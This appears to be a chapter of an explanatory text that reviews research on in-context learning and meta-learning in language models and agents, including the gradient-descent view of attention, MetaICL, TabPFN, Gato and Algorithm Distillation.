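Another way to look for learning is to test whether a model gets better at learning. In *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023) gave text-davinci-002 five tasks in a row in a single prompt. Each task was a "machine" that turned a number *x* into a number *y* along a straight line, with a little noise, and the model saw up to five points per machine. The lines sloped downwards, with an average slope of −2, and crossed the vertical axis at about −100.

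Before the first machine, the model predicted positive outputs that increased with *x*, so the researchers chose falling lines. After two machines it predicted falling lines, and after three its predicted starting value had moved from around zero to near −100. Its errors were smaller on the fifth machine than on the first. On the first machine, it had already matched a standard statistical method that assumes a straight line, although the prompt did not mention lines.

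The same happened with two-armed bandits, which the prompt presented as slot machines in five casinos. Before the first casino, the model's estimates of how many points a machine would deliver averaged 545. By the end they averaged 6.5, much closer to the true mean of zero. The model also began choosing the machine that seemed better more consistently, and after four casinos it did as well as the simple rule of always picking the machine with the best record.

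These improvements fit neither definition neatly. The model learned from the prompt what sort of task to expect before it had seen a point from the next machine, so it had not yet learned that machine's line. Nor did it recognise a particular line from training, because the lines were random. The network that predicted insect lengths had such expectations stored in its weights instead.

The extent of this learning is less clear. On 42 real datasets, most of the gain came from a better first guess, as the model learned to keep its predictions within the normal range of values. This requires much less than learning a rule. Earlier tasks helped more when they resembled the current one. GPT-4 also improved from task to task but did slightly worse than the older model overall.

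### New tasks from familiar parts

The tests with meaningless labels require less learning than they seem to. If a model can already tell good reviews from bad, it needs the examples only to determine which are labelled "foo" and which "bar". Choosing between these two possibilities takes one bit of information. Four symbols can be assigned to four news topics in 24 ways, and choosing one of those ways takes less than five bits. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn new labels by mapping them back to concepts from training, which they call an advanced form of task recognition.

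Li, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, turned this idea into a testable hypothesis. According to their structured task hypothesis, a model uses the examples to choose a series of tasks it has already learned, possibly in a new combination, and carries them out in turn. For example, it might first classify a review and then translate the result into the new label.

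One study tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights on two sets of reviews and one of news articles. One experiment replaced each answer with an arbitrary one and left the texts unchanged. The largest model's accuracy was near chance with very few examples but rose above 80 per cent with more, and on two of the datasets it matched the model's ordinary performance. These altered tasks almost certainly never occurred in training, so the result rules out the simplest form of recognition.

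In a companion experiment, Li and colleagues left the answers unchanged and altered the texts in a similar way, including words such as "Review" and "Sentiment". Llama 2 scored near or below chance, even when examples filled its context window. The two altered tasks are equally hard for someone who knows no English. The researchers therefore argued that a general learning algorithm should have managed both, and that the model must have relied on parts of the task it already knew.

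Further experiments supported the idea of two steps. Across 500 arbitrary relabellings, the model's success at learning the relabelling alone correlated modestly, between 0.34 and 0.42, with its success on the whole altered task. Familiar relabellings were also easier to learn. On a dataset with many classes, the model scored 95.8 per cent when the new labels were synonyms of the old ones and 59.8 per cent when they were random words.

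The evidence for composition is better than the evidence against learning. The researchers trained a simple statistical classifier on the same examples to check that the altered texts were learnable. It scored about 50 per cent, against 41 for guessing, so there was little for any learner to find. Altering the texts also removes everything a model's weights contribute to reading them. A person asked to sort reviews written in an unknown cipher would probably fail after 32 examples too, but that wouldn't show that people can't learn. The team acknowledges that it tested only one family of models and that its formal treatment is incomplete.

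Composition could also explain GPT-3's success at removing stray symbols from words, since the task needs only spelling and selective copying. That success therefore does not show that the model had seen such puzzles in training.

### One gradient step by hand

Some researchers go much further and argue that a transformer runs a learning algorithm, gradient descent, as it processes the prompt. A small example shows how that is possible.

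Suppose that each input is a pair of numbers and that the output is a weighted sum of them, *y* = *w* · *x*, with unknown *w*. The prompt contains two examples:

- *x* = (1, 0), *y* = 2
- *x* = (0, 1), *y* = −1

The query is (1, 1). Gradient descent starts from *w* = (0, 0) and tries to reduce half the sum of squared errors:

*L*(*w*) = ½ Σᵢ (*w* · *x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

The gradient is Σᵢ (*w* · *x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ) *x*ᵢ. At the starting point this is −2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (−2, 1). A step of size 1 in the opposite direction gives *w* = (2, −1), which predicts 2 − 1 = 1 for the query.

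Linear attention, the version without the softmax, gets the same number without ever computing *w*. Let the inputs serve as keys and the outputs as values. The layer multiplies each output by the overlap between its input and the query, then adds up the results. Both overlaps are 1, so the prediction is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 1. The two calculations agree for any examples and any query, because they differ only in the order of multiplication:

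(Σᵢ *y*ᵢ *x*ᵢ) · *q* = Σᵢ *y*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ · *q*)

More layers can take more steps. With a step size of 0.5, one layer predicts 0.5 for the query. If the same layer also replaces each example's output with the remaining error, the outputs become 1 and −0.5. The next layer repeats the procedure on these outputs and adds 0.25, raising the prediction to 0.75. A third layer raises it to 0.875, and with further layers the prediction approaches 1.

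Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues presented this construction in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022). To check whether training finds it, they trained a single layer of linear attention on regression problems, each with ten examples of ten numbers and a newly drawn rule. The trained layer's predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step, and its weights matched the construction once the researchers allowed for equivalent ways of scaling them. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to transform the inputs in a way that speeds up the descent.

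In parallel, Ekin Akyürek and others built a different set of weights, in which a chain of full transformer layers performs one gradient step. They also showed that trained transformers could match the performance of models fitted by gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether training arrives at the weights Akyürek's group built.

The equation above is also a reason not to read too much into the word "algorithm". Its right-hand side describes a method that stores every example and weights each answer by how similar its input is to the query. Statisticians call this kernel smoothing, and it uses no loss function or gradient. For one layer, gradient descent and weighting by similarity describe the same arithmetic. The paper nevertheless calls its trained networks mesa-optimisers, a term that Hubinger's group had reserved for systems that search through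 options.

### From regression to language models

Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesised that language models learn in context by similar mechanisms, but they expected their results to explain only "a limited part of a complex process". Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, applied the idea to language models trained on ordinary text. Leaving out the softmax, they showed that attending to the examples has the same effect as adding a correction to a table of weights:

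Δ*W* = Σᵢ (value of token *i*) ⊗ (key of token *i*)

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one list by every entry of the other. The change that gradient descent makes to a simple layer also has this form, with error signals in place of the values. Dai and colleagues therefore described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

The shared form is weaker evidence than the regression result because the formula does not require the values to be errors. In the worked example they are errors because the starting weights predict zero for everything, but in a language model they are whatever the trained weights compute.

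They also compared fine-tuning and in-context learning in practice, on six classification datasets and models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on up to 32 examples, changing only the weights that produce keys and values, and separately put the same examples in a prompt. In the smaller model, in-context learning correctly answered 85.6 per cent of the questions whose answers fine-tuning had corrected. In the larger model, it correctly answered 89.4 per cent.

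Those percentages are high largely because in-context learning was much more accurate than fine-tuning. On one sentiment dataset, the smaller model got 70.5 per cent of questions right without examples, 73.9 per cent after fine-tuning and 92.7 per cent with examples in the prompt. With examples, it correctly answered 91.8 per cent of the questions that fine-tuning had corrected, about the same as its score on all questions. Those questions are probably harder than average, so accuracy may not explain all of the overlap, but it would explain most of it. The two methods also shifted the attention outputs in related directions, with an average similarity of about 0.2 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and random changes score about 0.

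The main objection to this line of work comes from Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*. They distinguish the claim that some transformer weights carry out gradient descent on a given task from the stronger claim that the weights of ordinary language models do so on any well-defined task. The regression studies support only the weaker claim, because the researchers trained their networks on series of regression examples and tested them on more of the same, whereas language models learn from text that nobody arranged in this way.

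Shen and colleagues also compared the constructed weights with those of real models. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the regression construction would need more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in the key and query tables to be zero, but the actual tables have far fewer entries near zero. In GPT-J, few-shot accuracy on a news dataset stayed about the same while the weights kept changing during a stretch of training, so the ability can't depend on one exact setting of the weights.

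Shen and colleagues also argue that language models are sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt, whereas gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order. This is evidence only against batch gradient descent, because Dai's group fine-tuned on one example at a time, in the order of the prompt, and that procedure can also depend on order. The direct comparison in LLaMA-7B is stronger evidence, since in-context learning and gradient descent changed the model's output probabilities in different ways. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis.

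Li and colleagues also found a mismatch in Llama 2. On their arbitrary relabellings, a linear model trained by gradient descent scored almost 100 per cent, while Llama 2 scored 59.8 per cent on the dataset with many classes. The two models also differed in which relabellings were difficult for them. The right pair was always in the prompt, so an induction head that could copy any pattern would not have failed so often.

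Experiments on activations show part of what language models compute from examples. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B prompts whose examples illustrated a factual relation, and corrupted versions whose examples no longer agreed. At one stage of processing, the model represents each token by 4,096 numbers. Copying a component of this representation with about 70 dimensions from the intact run into the corrupted one restored 78.8 per cent of the lost accuracy, while copying the rest restored none. Inserting the component for a different relation shifted the answers towards that relation.

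The model thus appears to condense the examples into a compact representation of the task, which then guides its answer. We would expect this if the model were recognising the task, and the relations were factual ones it could have known from training. But a learning algorithm would also have to store its result somewhere, so the finding does not show how the model arrives at the representation.

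### Is it meta-learning?

If language models only recognised tasks, the outer loop would have stored a collection of tasks in the weights, and the inner loop would select among them. This would still have the structure of meta-learning. The ideal predictor that Ortega's group described does only this when it weighs a list of known sources. But "learning to learn" would overstate what the model does, because the collection would be fixed once training ended, and a developer with a task that wasn't in it would have to change the weights.

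The name "in-context learning" fits better if the model combines steps it already knows. A model that knows 100 steps could carry out 10,000 different two-step sequences, most of which might never have appeared in its training text. It could learn many new tasks from examples, but none that needed a step it lacked. This reading has the best support in language models so far, though the evidence comes mainly from a single model family.

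In-context learning would be learning in the full sense if the forward pass ran gradient descent or some other general learning algorithm. So far, the clear evidence that this happens comes from networks that researchers meta-trained on regression with the aim of producing in-context learning.

People don't require systems built for meta-learning to be fully general. The bandit networks trained on linked arms did worse when the arms were unrelated, and people still call them meta-learners. By that standard, a large language model that picks up arbitrary labels from 16 examples is meta-learning, even if it uses concepts from training to do so. A small model doesn't meet the standard if it gives the same answers whatever the labels are.

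## What deliberate training for in-context learning adds

Developers can also train a language model specifically to use the examples in its prompt. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *MetaICL*, did this with a GPT-2 model of 770 million weights that had already learned from ordinary web text. (Sewon Min also led the later study of random labels.)

### Practice with examples

At each step of this extra training, the program picked one task and drew 17 examples of it. It put 16 of them in the prompt with their answers and asked for the answer to the last one. The loss counted only that answer:

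loss = −log *p*(*y*₁₇ | *x*₁, *y*₁, …, *x*₁₆, *y*₁₆, *x*₁₇)

The tasks came from 142 existing datasets and included question answering, topic classification and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Min and colleagues split the datasets into training and test tasks in seven ways, with no task in both sets of the same split. In all, they tested the model on 52 different tasks.

They also tried a reversed format, in which each label comes before its text. The model computes the probability of the new text after each possible label, and the answer is the label that gives the highest probability. The table compares the model before and after the extra training, with 16 examples in the prompt in both cases. Scores are percentages, averaged over the test tasks.

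| Training tasks → test tasks | Usual format, before | Usual format, after | Reversed format, before | Reversed format, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large datasets → small datasets | 38.2 | 43.3 | 43.1 | 49.1 |
| Classification → other classification | 37.4 | 43.4 | 46.3 | 50.7 |
| Anything else → classification | 37.4 | 38.1 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Question answering → other question answering | 40.1 | 46.0 | 40.8 | 44.9 |
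| Anything else → question answering | 40.1 | 38.5 | 40.8 | 41.9 |
| Anything else → whether a sentence follows | 34.0 | 49.0 | 39.9 | 54.6 |
| Anything else → paraphrase | 33.7 | 33.1 | 45.4 | 52.2 |

The largest gain, about 15 points in both formats, was in judging whether one sentence follows from another, a kind of task not included in training. Min and colleagues stress that the method helps most when the test tasks differ from the training tasks. The results in the reversed format fit this claim in two of the four "anything else" rows, but in the usual format three of those rows show almost no gain or a small loss.

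Some of the improvement might come from practice at language tasks in general, so the researchers trained another copy of the model on the same tasks without examples in the prompt. When the test tasks were small datasets, this copy scored 35.6 per cent, against 43.3 for the model trained with examples. When both training and test tasks were question answering, the two scored almost the same (45.7 and 46.0), which suggests that the improvement there came mostly from practice at answering questions.

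Variety mattered more than the number of tasks. After training on 13 varied tasks, the model scored 45.6 per cent in the usual format, higher than after training on all 61 large datasets. With 13 tasks confined to sentiment, topics and hate speech, it scored 38.8, barely above the 38.2 it scored without this training.

In the reversed format, the trained model roughly matched GPT-J, which has almost eight times as many weights and had no extra training. It beat GPT-J in three of the seven comparisons and trailed in four, by at most about 5 points. However, a written instruction helped nearly as much as the training. On 12 tasks that had instructions, adding one to the prompt raised the untrained model's score from 34.5 to 45.2 per cent in the usual format. The best combination of training and instructions reached 46.9 per cent.

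### Scrambled digits

GPT-2 could already learn from a prompt a little before this training began. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, started from random weights, so anything their network learned about using examples came from the tasks they generated. They began with MNIST, a collection of images of the ten handwritten digits, and turned it into many tasks by scrambling it. Each task had its own random table of numbers *A*, which mixed the pixels of every image, and its own reshuffling *ρ* of the ten labels:

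new input = *A* *x*,  new label = *ρ*(*y*)

A digit treated this way looks like noise to a person. But two sevens usually still resemble each other more than a seven resembles a two, so a learner can tell the digits apart once it has seen some labels. The transformer received a series of scrambled images from one task and predicted each one's label from the labelled images before it.

With few tasks, the network memorised them all and did not improve as it saw more examples. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which training task it was facing, and it improved within a sequence only on tasks from its training. With 8,192 or more tasks, a large enough network also improved on scramblings that were not in its training data. It could learn from scrambled pictures of clothing just as well as a network that had trained on them.

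After 99 examples of a new task, the trained transformer labelled 73.7 per cent of digits and 62.2 per cent of clothes correctly. An ordinary network that adjusted its weights by gradient descent on the same examples got 70.3 and 50.8 per cent. On small photographs of objects such as cars and birds, the transformer reached only 19.4 per cent, where guessing gives 10. It had learned a general procedure but nothing specific to photographs. Accuracy rose to about 45 per cent when Kirsch and colleagues passed the images through a network already trained on photographs before giving them to the transformer.

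The size of a network's working memory predicted these results better than its number of weights did. An LSTM, whose working memory is limited to its hidden state, got 25.4 per cent of the digits right. A transformer has a larger working memory because it keeps keys and values for every example in every layer.

Training also stalled for about 35,000 steps, when the loss hardly fell, before the loss dropped sharply. During this plateau, the network learned small accidental regularities in its training tasks and got slightly worse on new tasks. Training on more tasks lengthened the plateau, so some runs were still on it when the researchers stopped them at 50,000 steps. Larger batches, which make each weight update less noisy, shortened the plateau.

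The most effective remedy was to make part of the training easier by always using the same assignment of labels in a fraction of each batch. The plateau disappeared, and the network went from memorising that assignment to learning in general. Singh's group had a similarly surprising finding, that memorised labels helped an induction circuit form. Kirsch and colleagues suggest that language also contains easy parts that a network can memorise on its way to something more general. If so, web text might have an advantage over tasks designed to make memorising useless.

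So an ability can be hard to predict even when researchers intend it and build it into the training objective and data. Someone who had tested only smaller networks, or stopped training at step 30,000, would have seen little sign of the ability.

### Invented tables

The most successful system of this kind works on tables. A hospital might have a table with one row per patient, columns for age and test results, and a last column recording who recovered. The task is to fill in the last column for new patients. For about twenty years the best methods have been gradient-boosted trees, such as CatBoost and XGBoost. These add up the outputs of many small decision trees and must be fitted to each table separately.

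*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes TabPFN, a transformer that takes the whole table as its context. The rows with known answers serve as examples, and the network predicts the missing answers in a single pass without changing its weights.

Its training used around 100 million artificial tables. To make each one, a program draws a random diagram of causes and effects, feeds random numbers in at the top, and passes them along the arrows. At each arrow, a small neural network, a decision tree or some other function transforms the numbers and adds noise. The program then picks some points in the diagram as columns and another as the answer column, and hides some of the answers for the network being trained to predict.

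The network that predicts best on such tables approximates the Bayesian mixture over all the diagrams the program could have drawn. The designers therefore control what the network learns by choosing what to put in the tables. For example, they left entries out of the artificial tables, and the network learned to handle missing entries without the designers writing a rule for them.

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. They rescaled the scores so that the best method on each dataset got 1 and the worst got 0. On classification, TabPFN averaged 0.939 with default settings, compared with 0.752 for CatBoost. After both were tuned for hours, the averages were 0.952 and 0.822. The margin was smaller for predicting quantities (0.923 against 0.872 with default settings). Rescaling makes small differences look large, so these figures reflect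 how consistently TabPFN won more than how many more answers it got right.

TabPFN took an average of 2.8 seconds per classification dataset and beat methods that had been tuned for four hours. That time excludes TabPFN's own training, which took two weeks on eight graphics cards, though developers do this only once for all tables. Once trained on a table of 10,000 rows, CatBoost makes a single prediction in 0.0002 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for TabPFN. Hollmann and colleagues, who developed TabPFN, expected the older methods to do better on larger tables and on quantities that jump abruptly.

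The first TabPFN took up to 1,000 rows and 100 columns. In *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), Prior Labs, the company that develops the system, reports that the new version has limits of a million rows and 6,000 columns and ranks first on seven benchmarks. The company also acknowledges that ordinary neural networks, after tuning, still do better on very large tables, and on tests where the new rows come from a later period than the examples or from a group absent from them, such as another hospital. Earlier versions had done worse on such tests, and Prior Labs responded partly by adding more grouped data to the artificial tables.

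Outside comparisons are less one-sided. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), the previous version, TabPFN-3, beat XGBoost on small diabetes and heart disease datasets. XGBoost scored higher on two large collections of intensive-care records, by 0.819 to 0.792 on MIMIC and 0.792 to 0.759 on eICU.

### Several attempts at one task

A language model acting as an agent, such as one shopping on a website, often gets more than one attempt. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores each attempt separately, so it doesn't reward the model for using one attempt to learn something that helps in later ones. Suppose a cautious agent succeeds 60 per cent of the time on every attempt, while another agent always uses its first attempt to explore the site, failing the task, and then succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Scored on a single attempt, the cautious agent does better, by 0.6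 to 0. Over three attempts, the exploring agent averages 1.9 successes and the cautious agent 1.8. If only the last attempt counts, the exploring agent does better, by 0.95 to 0.6.

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) introduces LaMer, a method that trains language models across several attempts at a task. Between attempts, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, which stays in its context. LaMer improved on reinforcement learning baselines by 11 per cent on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 14 per cent on Minesweeper and 19 per cent on a simulated web shop. It also did better on harder and unfamiliar tasks. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the reward from the final attempt as the objective and extends the approach to settings with several agents, where the model has to find and exploit an opponent's habits.

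Both methods apply the training approach of the 2016 bandit experiments to language models that have already learned a great deal. The bandit network had to learn everything from its series of problems, whereas a language model can already draw conclusions from feedback and the new training teaches it to seek that feedback.

### An instruction that did not transfer

Changing the weights of a large model is expensive, and customers of a hosted model usually can't do it. Byrne, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users*, tried to meta-learn a text instruction instead, treating each user as a task. The outer loop improved this one instruction, which told a frozen model how to summarise any user's history. The inner loop applied it to one user and used the summary to predict that user's choices. The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, repeatedly rewrote the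 instruction based on its failed predictions. The researchers used 40 users for training, 30 to select the best version and 200 to test it.

| Method | News categories: correct (%) | Product ratings: average error (1–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 64.5 | 0.500 |
| Summary of another user's history | 66.5 | 0.565 |
| Original hand-written instruction | 77.5 | 0.400 |
| Instruction after training | 76.5 | 0.425 |
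| Instruction trained on mismatched users | 74.0 | 0.425 |
| 20 of the user's own past items in the prompt | 79.0 | 0.250 |

Training the instruction didn't help. The differences between the three instructions were within the margin of error, including the one trained with each user's history replaced by someone else's. Few-shot prompting with the user's own ratings was clearly better than any summary at predicting new ratings.

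Byrne and colleagues attribute the failure to the training score, which they say could not distinguish a user's own history from a stranger's. Their evidence for this is weak. They compared the two on only 30 users with two questions each, found that the right history scored 3 points higher on the news task, and could not exclude a difference of up to 12. This small test could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in their main results, where a summary of the right user's history beat a stranger's by 8 points or more.

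The negative result is sound, but it covers only one model, two tasks and one way of rewriting prompts, with few users to learn from. It suggests that a frozen model's ordinary in-context learning is hard to improve on by putting better advice in its prompt. It doesn't count against MetaICL or LaMer, which change the weights.

### What design buys

Deliberate training makes in-context learning more reliable. Min and colleagues tested every task with five different sets of examples. In the reversed format, on the small datasets, the model without this training averaged 43.1 per cent across the sets but scored 38.5 with the least helpful one. After training, it averaged 49.1 and scored 46.8 with the least helpful set, a drop half as large.

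Networks trained deliberately for in-context learning can also be much smaller. The 2025 version of TabPFN used 7 million weights for classification, 1/25,000 as many as GPT-3. The comparison favors TabPFN because it can only fill in tables, but a network evidently needs few weights to learn from examples if it doesn't also have to store French or the names of politicians.

The third advantage, a known scope, is only partial. Prior Labs can inspect the program that makes its artificial tables, so it knows where to make a change when a weakness appears, whereas nobody can write down the distribution of tasks behind GPT-3. But a hospital that knows what a network was trained on still doesn't know whether its own records resemble the training tables, and the intensive-care results show that sometimes they don't.

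Deliberate training requires someone to supply the tasks. Min and colleagues relied on 142 datasets that other people had built, and a poor choice of 13 made the training nearly useless. Kirsch and colleagues could generate as many tasks as they liked, but these were all scrambled versions of one problem. Kirsch (2025), in *Automating AI Research*, observes that most meta-learning produces systems that learn quickly on tasks like those in training and generalise poorly beyond them. GPT-3 used invented words and removed stray punctuation, though nobody had chosen either as a training task. Nobody has yet written a set of tasks that could replace web text in producing such a broad ability, and both MetaICL and LaMer start from models already trained on web text.

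### Is any deployed model's ability still unplanned?

The two kinds of training have become harder to tell apart since 2020. After learning from web text, most models that the public uses go through post-training, in which developers train them further on instructions, conversations and tasks with rewards. This has much the same form as meta-training, though developers may not think of it that way. It rewards models for using what came earlier in a conversation and, in coding tasks with error messages, for learning from failed attempts.

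Post-training also changes how models learn from examples, as the instruction-tuned PaLM models showed. The choice of post-training data matters too. In Min's experiments, models trained with instructions but no examples scored 37.1 per cent on the 12 tasks, while those trained with examples but no instructions scored 40.4 per cent.

In-context learning is therefore unlikely to be wholly unplanned in any widely used chatbot of 2026. Its developers expected the ability and probably tested for it, and at least some of their training data rewarded it. Unplanned in-context learning is more likely in models released without post-training, such as Evo2, a DNA model. Outsiders can't tell how much of a commercial chatbot's ability comes from web text and how much from later training. To find out, they would need few-shot scores for the same model before and after post-training, and a description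 of the prompts the developers used during post-training.

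## Generalist agents: does the ability appear when models act?

GPT-3 learned to use examples by training on text that people had written for other purposes. If varied data and next-token prediction are enough, the same method might produce an agent that sees a demonstration of an unfamiliar game or robot task and then performs it. The best-known early test case is DeepMind's Gato. It is a generalist agent, meaning one network with one set of weights that acts in many environments. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022, *A Generalist Agent*) modeled it partly on GPT-3. Gato plays video games, captions pictures, chats and stacks blocks with a robot arm.

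### One sequence for words, pictures and movements

Gato's program turns everything the network sees or does into a single row of tokens:

- Text becomes integers from 0 to 31,999, each of which stands for a word or part of a word.
- An image becomes a series of patches of 16 by 16 pixels, row by row.
- A button press becomes an integer from 0 to 1,023.
- A continuous quantity, such as the angle of a robot's joint, first becomes a number between −1 and 1. The program finds which of 1,024 equal intervals contains it and adds 32,000. A rescaled value of 0.5 lies in interval 768, so it becomes token 32,768.

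Each timestep in Gato's sequence contains the observations, then a separator, then the agent's action. When Gato plays a game, it receives the current screen and generates an action one token at a time. The game carries out the action and returns the next screen, which is added to the sequence.

The loss is the one used for language models, with a mask:

*L* = −Σₜ *m*ₜ log *p*(token *t* | tokens 1, …, *t* − 1)

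Here *m*ₜ is 1 if token *t* belongs to a text or a recorded action, and 0 if it belongs to an image or another observation. Gato therefore learns to predict which button an expert pressed after seeing a certain screen, but the loss doesn't train it to predict the next screen.

Gato therefore learned by imitation. Most of its data came from specialist agents that had each learned one task by reinforcement. Reed and colleagues kept only the episodes that earned at least 80 per cent of the expert's reward, which removed most of the specialists' poor early attempts. Control tasks made up 85 per cent of the training mix, and text and captioned images made up the rest.

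Gato has 1.2 billion weights, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3, because it had to be fast enough to control a robot in real time. It was trained on 604 tasks with a context window of 1,024 tokens. It scored above 50 on more than 450 of those tasks, on a scale where random actions score 0 and the expert scores 100. It did at least as well as the average human in 23 Atari games.

### A demonstration before a quarter of the sequences

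Many of these tasks look the same at the start. A robot arm facing a red, a green and a blue block might have to put red on blue or blue on green, and the camera image doesn't show which. Gato receives no task label, so Reed and colleagues used a prompt to identify the task. In 25 per cent of training sequences, they began with part of another episode of the same task, recorded from the same specialist agent. Half of these prompts came from the end of an episode, where the goal is often visible, and half from random points. They arranged the captioned images similarly, with five image-text pairs in a row.

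Reed and colleagues deliberately trained Gato to condition on demonstrations, whereas GPT-3's training sequences had combined unrelated documents. They then tested Gato with a successful demonstration in the prompt, so its scores on the 604 tasks include any help from the demonstrations.

Every training prompt showed a task that Gato was also learning in its weights. Gato could therefore benefit from a prompt just by recognising the task, and training gave it little practice at learning a task from a demonstration alone.

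### New tasks by fine-tuning

Reed and colleagues wrote that Gato would ideally learn a new task from demonstrations in its prompt, but the demonstrations did not fit in its 1,024-token context window. The block-stacking robot has two cameras, whose 128-by-128-pixel images together make 128 patches per timestep, so the window holds fewer than eight timesteps. The robot acts 20 times a second, so the prompt could cover less than 0.4 seconds of a 20-second attempt. In early tests on new environments, Gato did not perform significantly better with a prompt than without one.

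They therefore fine-tuned it. To find out what earlier training contributed, they kept four tasks out of the data and fine-tuned several networks on a limited number of demonstrations of each task. To save computation, they used a version with 364 million weights.

| Held-out task | What earlier training contributed |
|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a moving cart | Training on all the data worked best. Text and images alone gave no benefit. |
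| Assembly with a simulated robot arm | Training on all the data worked best, by a smaller margin. Text and images alone made results worse. |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Data from the same 3D world was enough to approach the maximum reward. Text and images also helped. |
| Boxing, an Atari game | Nothing. A network that started from random weights seemed to do best. |

The boxing result is the most surprising, since Gato had trained on dozens of other Atari games. Reed and colleagues suggest that the game looks too different from everything else in the data.

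Fine-tuning worked much better on a real robot. All of Gato's stacking data showed a red block going onto a blue one. The researchers spent 2 hours and 45 minutes recording 500 demonstrations of blue on green with a 3D mouse. They then fine-tuned Gato on these and some simulated demonstrations, after which it succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts. A network that learned the new task from scratch usually moved towards the blue block and sometimes lifted it, but completed a stable stack in only 0.5 per cent of attempts (1 of 200).

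Gato had evidently learned a great deal that carried over, but it did so as a good starting point for changing the weights, which MAML was designed to produce with a special objective. The result is not evidence that Gato could learn from its context.

DeepMind's next robot model, *RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023), also relied on fine-tuning. It kept Gato's architecture but specified each task with a picture of the finished result. Its context window still held 1,024 tokens, or roughly three timesteps. RoboCat adapted to new tasks, and to a robot arm with an unfamiliar three-fingered hand, by fine-tuning on 100 to 1,000 demonstrations. The fine-tuned copies then practised on their own and produced data for training the next version.

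A variant of RoboCat trained only on stacking and building tasks scored zero on the blue-on-green task before fine-tuning and 88 per cent after fine-tuning on the same 500 demonstrations. Its training data was closer to the new task than most of Gato's, but the model also processed images differently and learned to predict future images, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

### Recording how an agent learns

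Gato's training data may have limited it, in addition to its short context window. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue that networks like Gato cannot improve by trial and error because their training data, such as an expert's episodes, shows what to do but doesn't show an agent getting better at it.

Their method, Algorithm Distillation, changes the data. They trained a separate reinforcement learning agent on each of many tasks and saved its whole history, from the first random moves to mastery. A transformer then learned to predict every action from the history before it:

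*L* = −Σₜ log *p*(action *t* | earlier observations, actions and rewards, observation *t*)

The loss is the same kind as Gato's, but the actions in these sequences get better as the history goes on. To predict them well, a network has to predict slightly better behaviour than it has just seen.

In one test, called Dark Room, the agent moves around a 9 by 9 grid with an invisible goal. It observes only its own position and returns to the middle of the room after each 20-step episode. With its weights frozen, the transformer explored until it found the goal, then used that information in later episodes. A harder version has an invisible key and an invisible door, which allows 81 × 81 = 6,561 different tasks. The transformer was trained on fewer than 2,000 of them but performed close to the best possible on tasks that were mostly new to it.

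Laskin and colleagues also trained the same architecture on expert episodes alone, as the closest equivalent to Gato. In most settings, this network failed to explore or learn. When they filled its context with the behaviour of a half-trained agent, it did slightly better than that agent and then stopped improving. The network trained on learning histories kept improving until it was close to optimal.

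Algorithm Distillation also depended on window length. It showed the first signs of learning when the window covered about one episode, and needed a window of two to four episodes to become nearly optimal. Since the expert-trained network failed even with long windows, a longer window alone would probably not have taught Gato to learn by trial and error. It might still have let Gato follow a full demonstration of a new task, which doesn't require exploring.

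A second way of arranging the data dispenses with learning histories. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network they called the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. Each training example contained a record of actions and rewards from one task, a situation from the same task, and the best action in that situation as the label. The researchers could supply the labels because they had generated the tasks and knew the answers. The network minimised

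−log *p*(best action | situation, record)

On a new task, the network starts with an empty record. It draws an action at random from its predicted probabilities, adds the result to the record, and repeats. In bandit problems with five arms, it explored about as well as algorithms designed for the purpose, although its training had not rewarded exploration.

This happens because the network should choose each arm with the probability that it is the best. Before the first pull, all five arms are equally likely to be the best, so it should choose each with a probability of 20 per cent. If the record later gives one arm a 70 per cent chance of being the best, the network should choose it 70 per cent of the time and try the others the rest of the time. This is Thompson sampling, which the 2016 bandit network had beaten. Lee and colleagues proved that their method is equivalent to a general form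 of it under certain conditions. Exploration was not part of the objective, but someone who worked through the mathematics could have predicted it.

### Billions of practice tasks

Both of these methods learn from recorded data. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team instead let an agent learn by practising, on a scale far beyond the early bandit problems. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes the agent, AdA, and the simulated 3D world in which it trained. Each task has its own goal and rules about what happens when objects meet. For instance, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close. Some rules are hidden, so the agent must experiment to discover them.

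AdA got between one and six trials at each training task. The world reset between trials, but AdA kept its memory. The tasks came from a pool of 25 billion, made by combining 50,000 layouts with 500,000 games. An automatic curriculum chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at that moment. Agents that trained on randomly chosen tasks did much worse.

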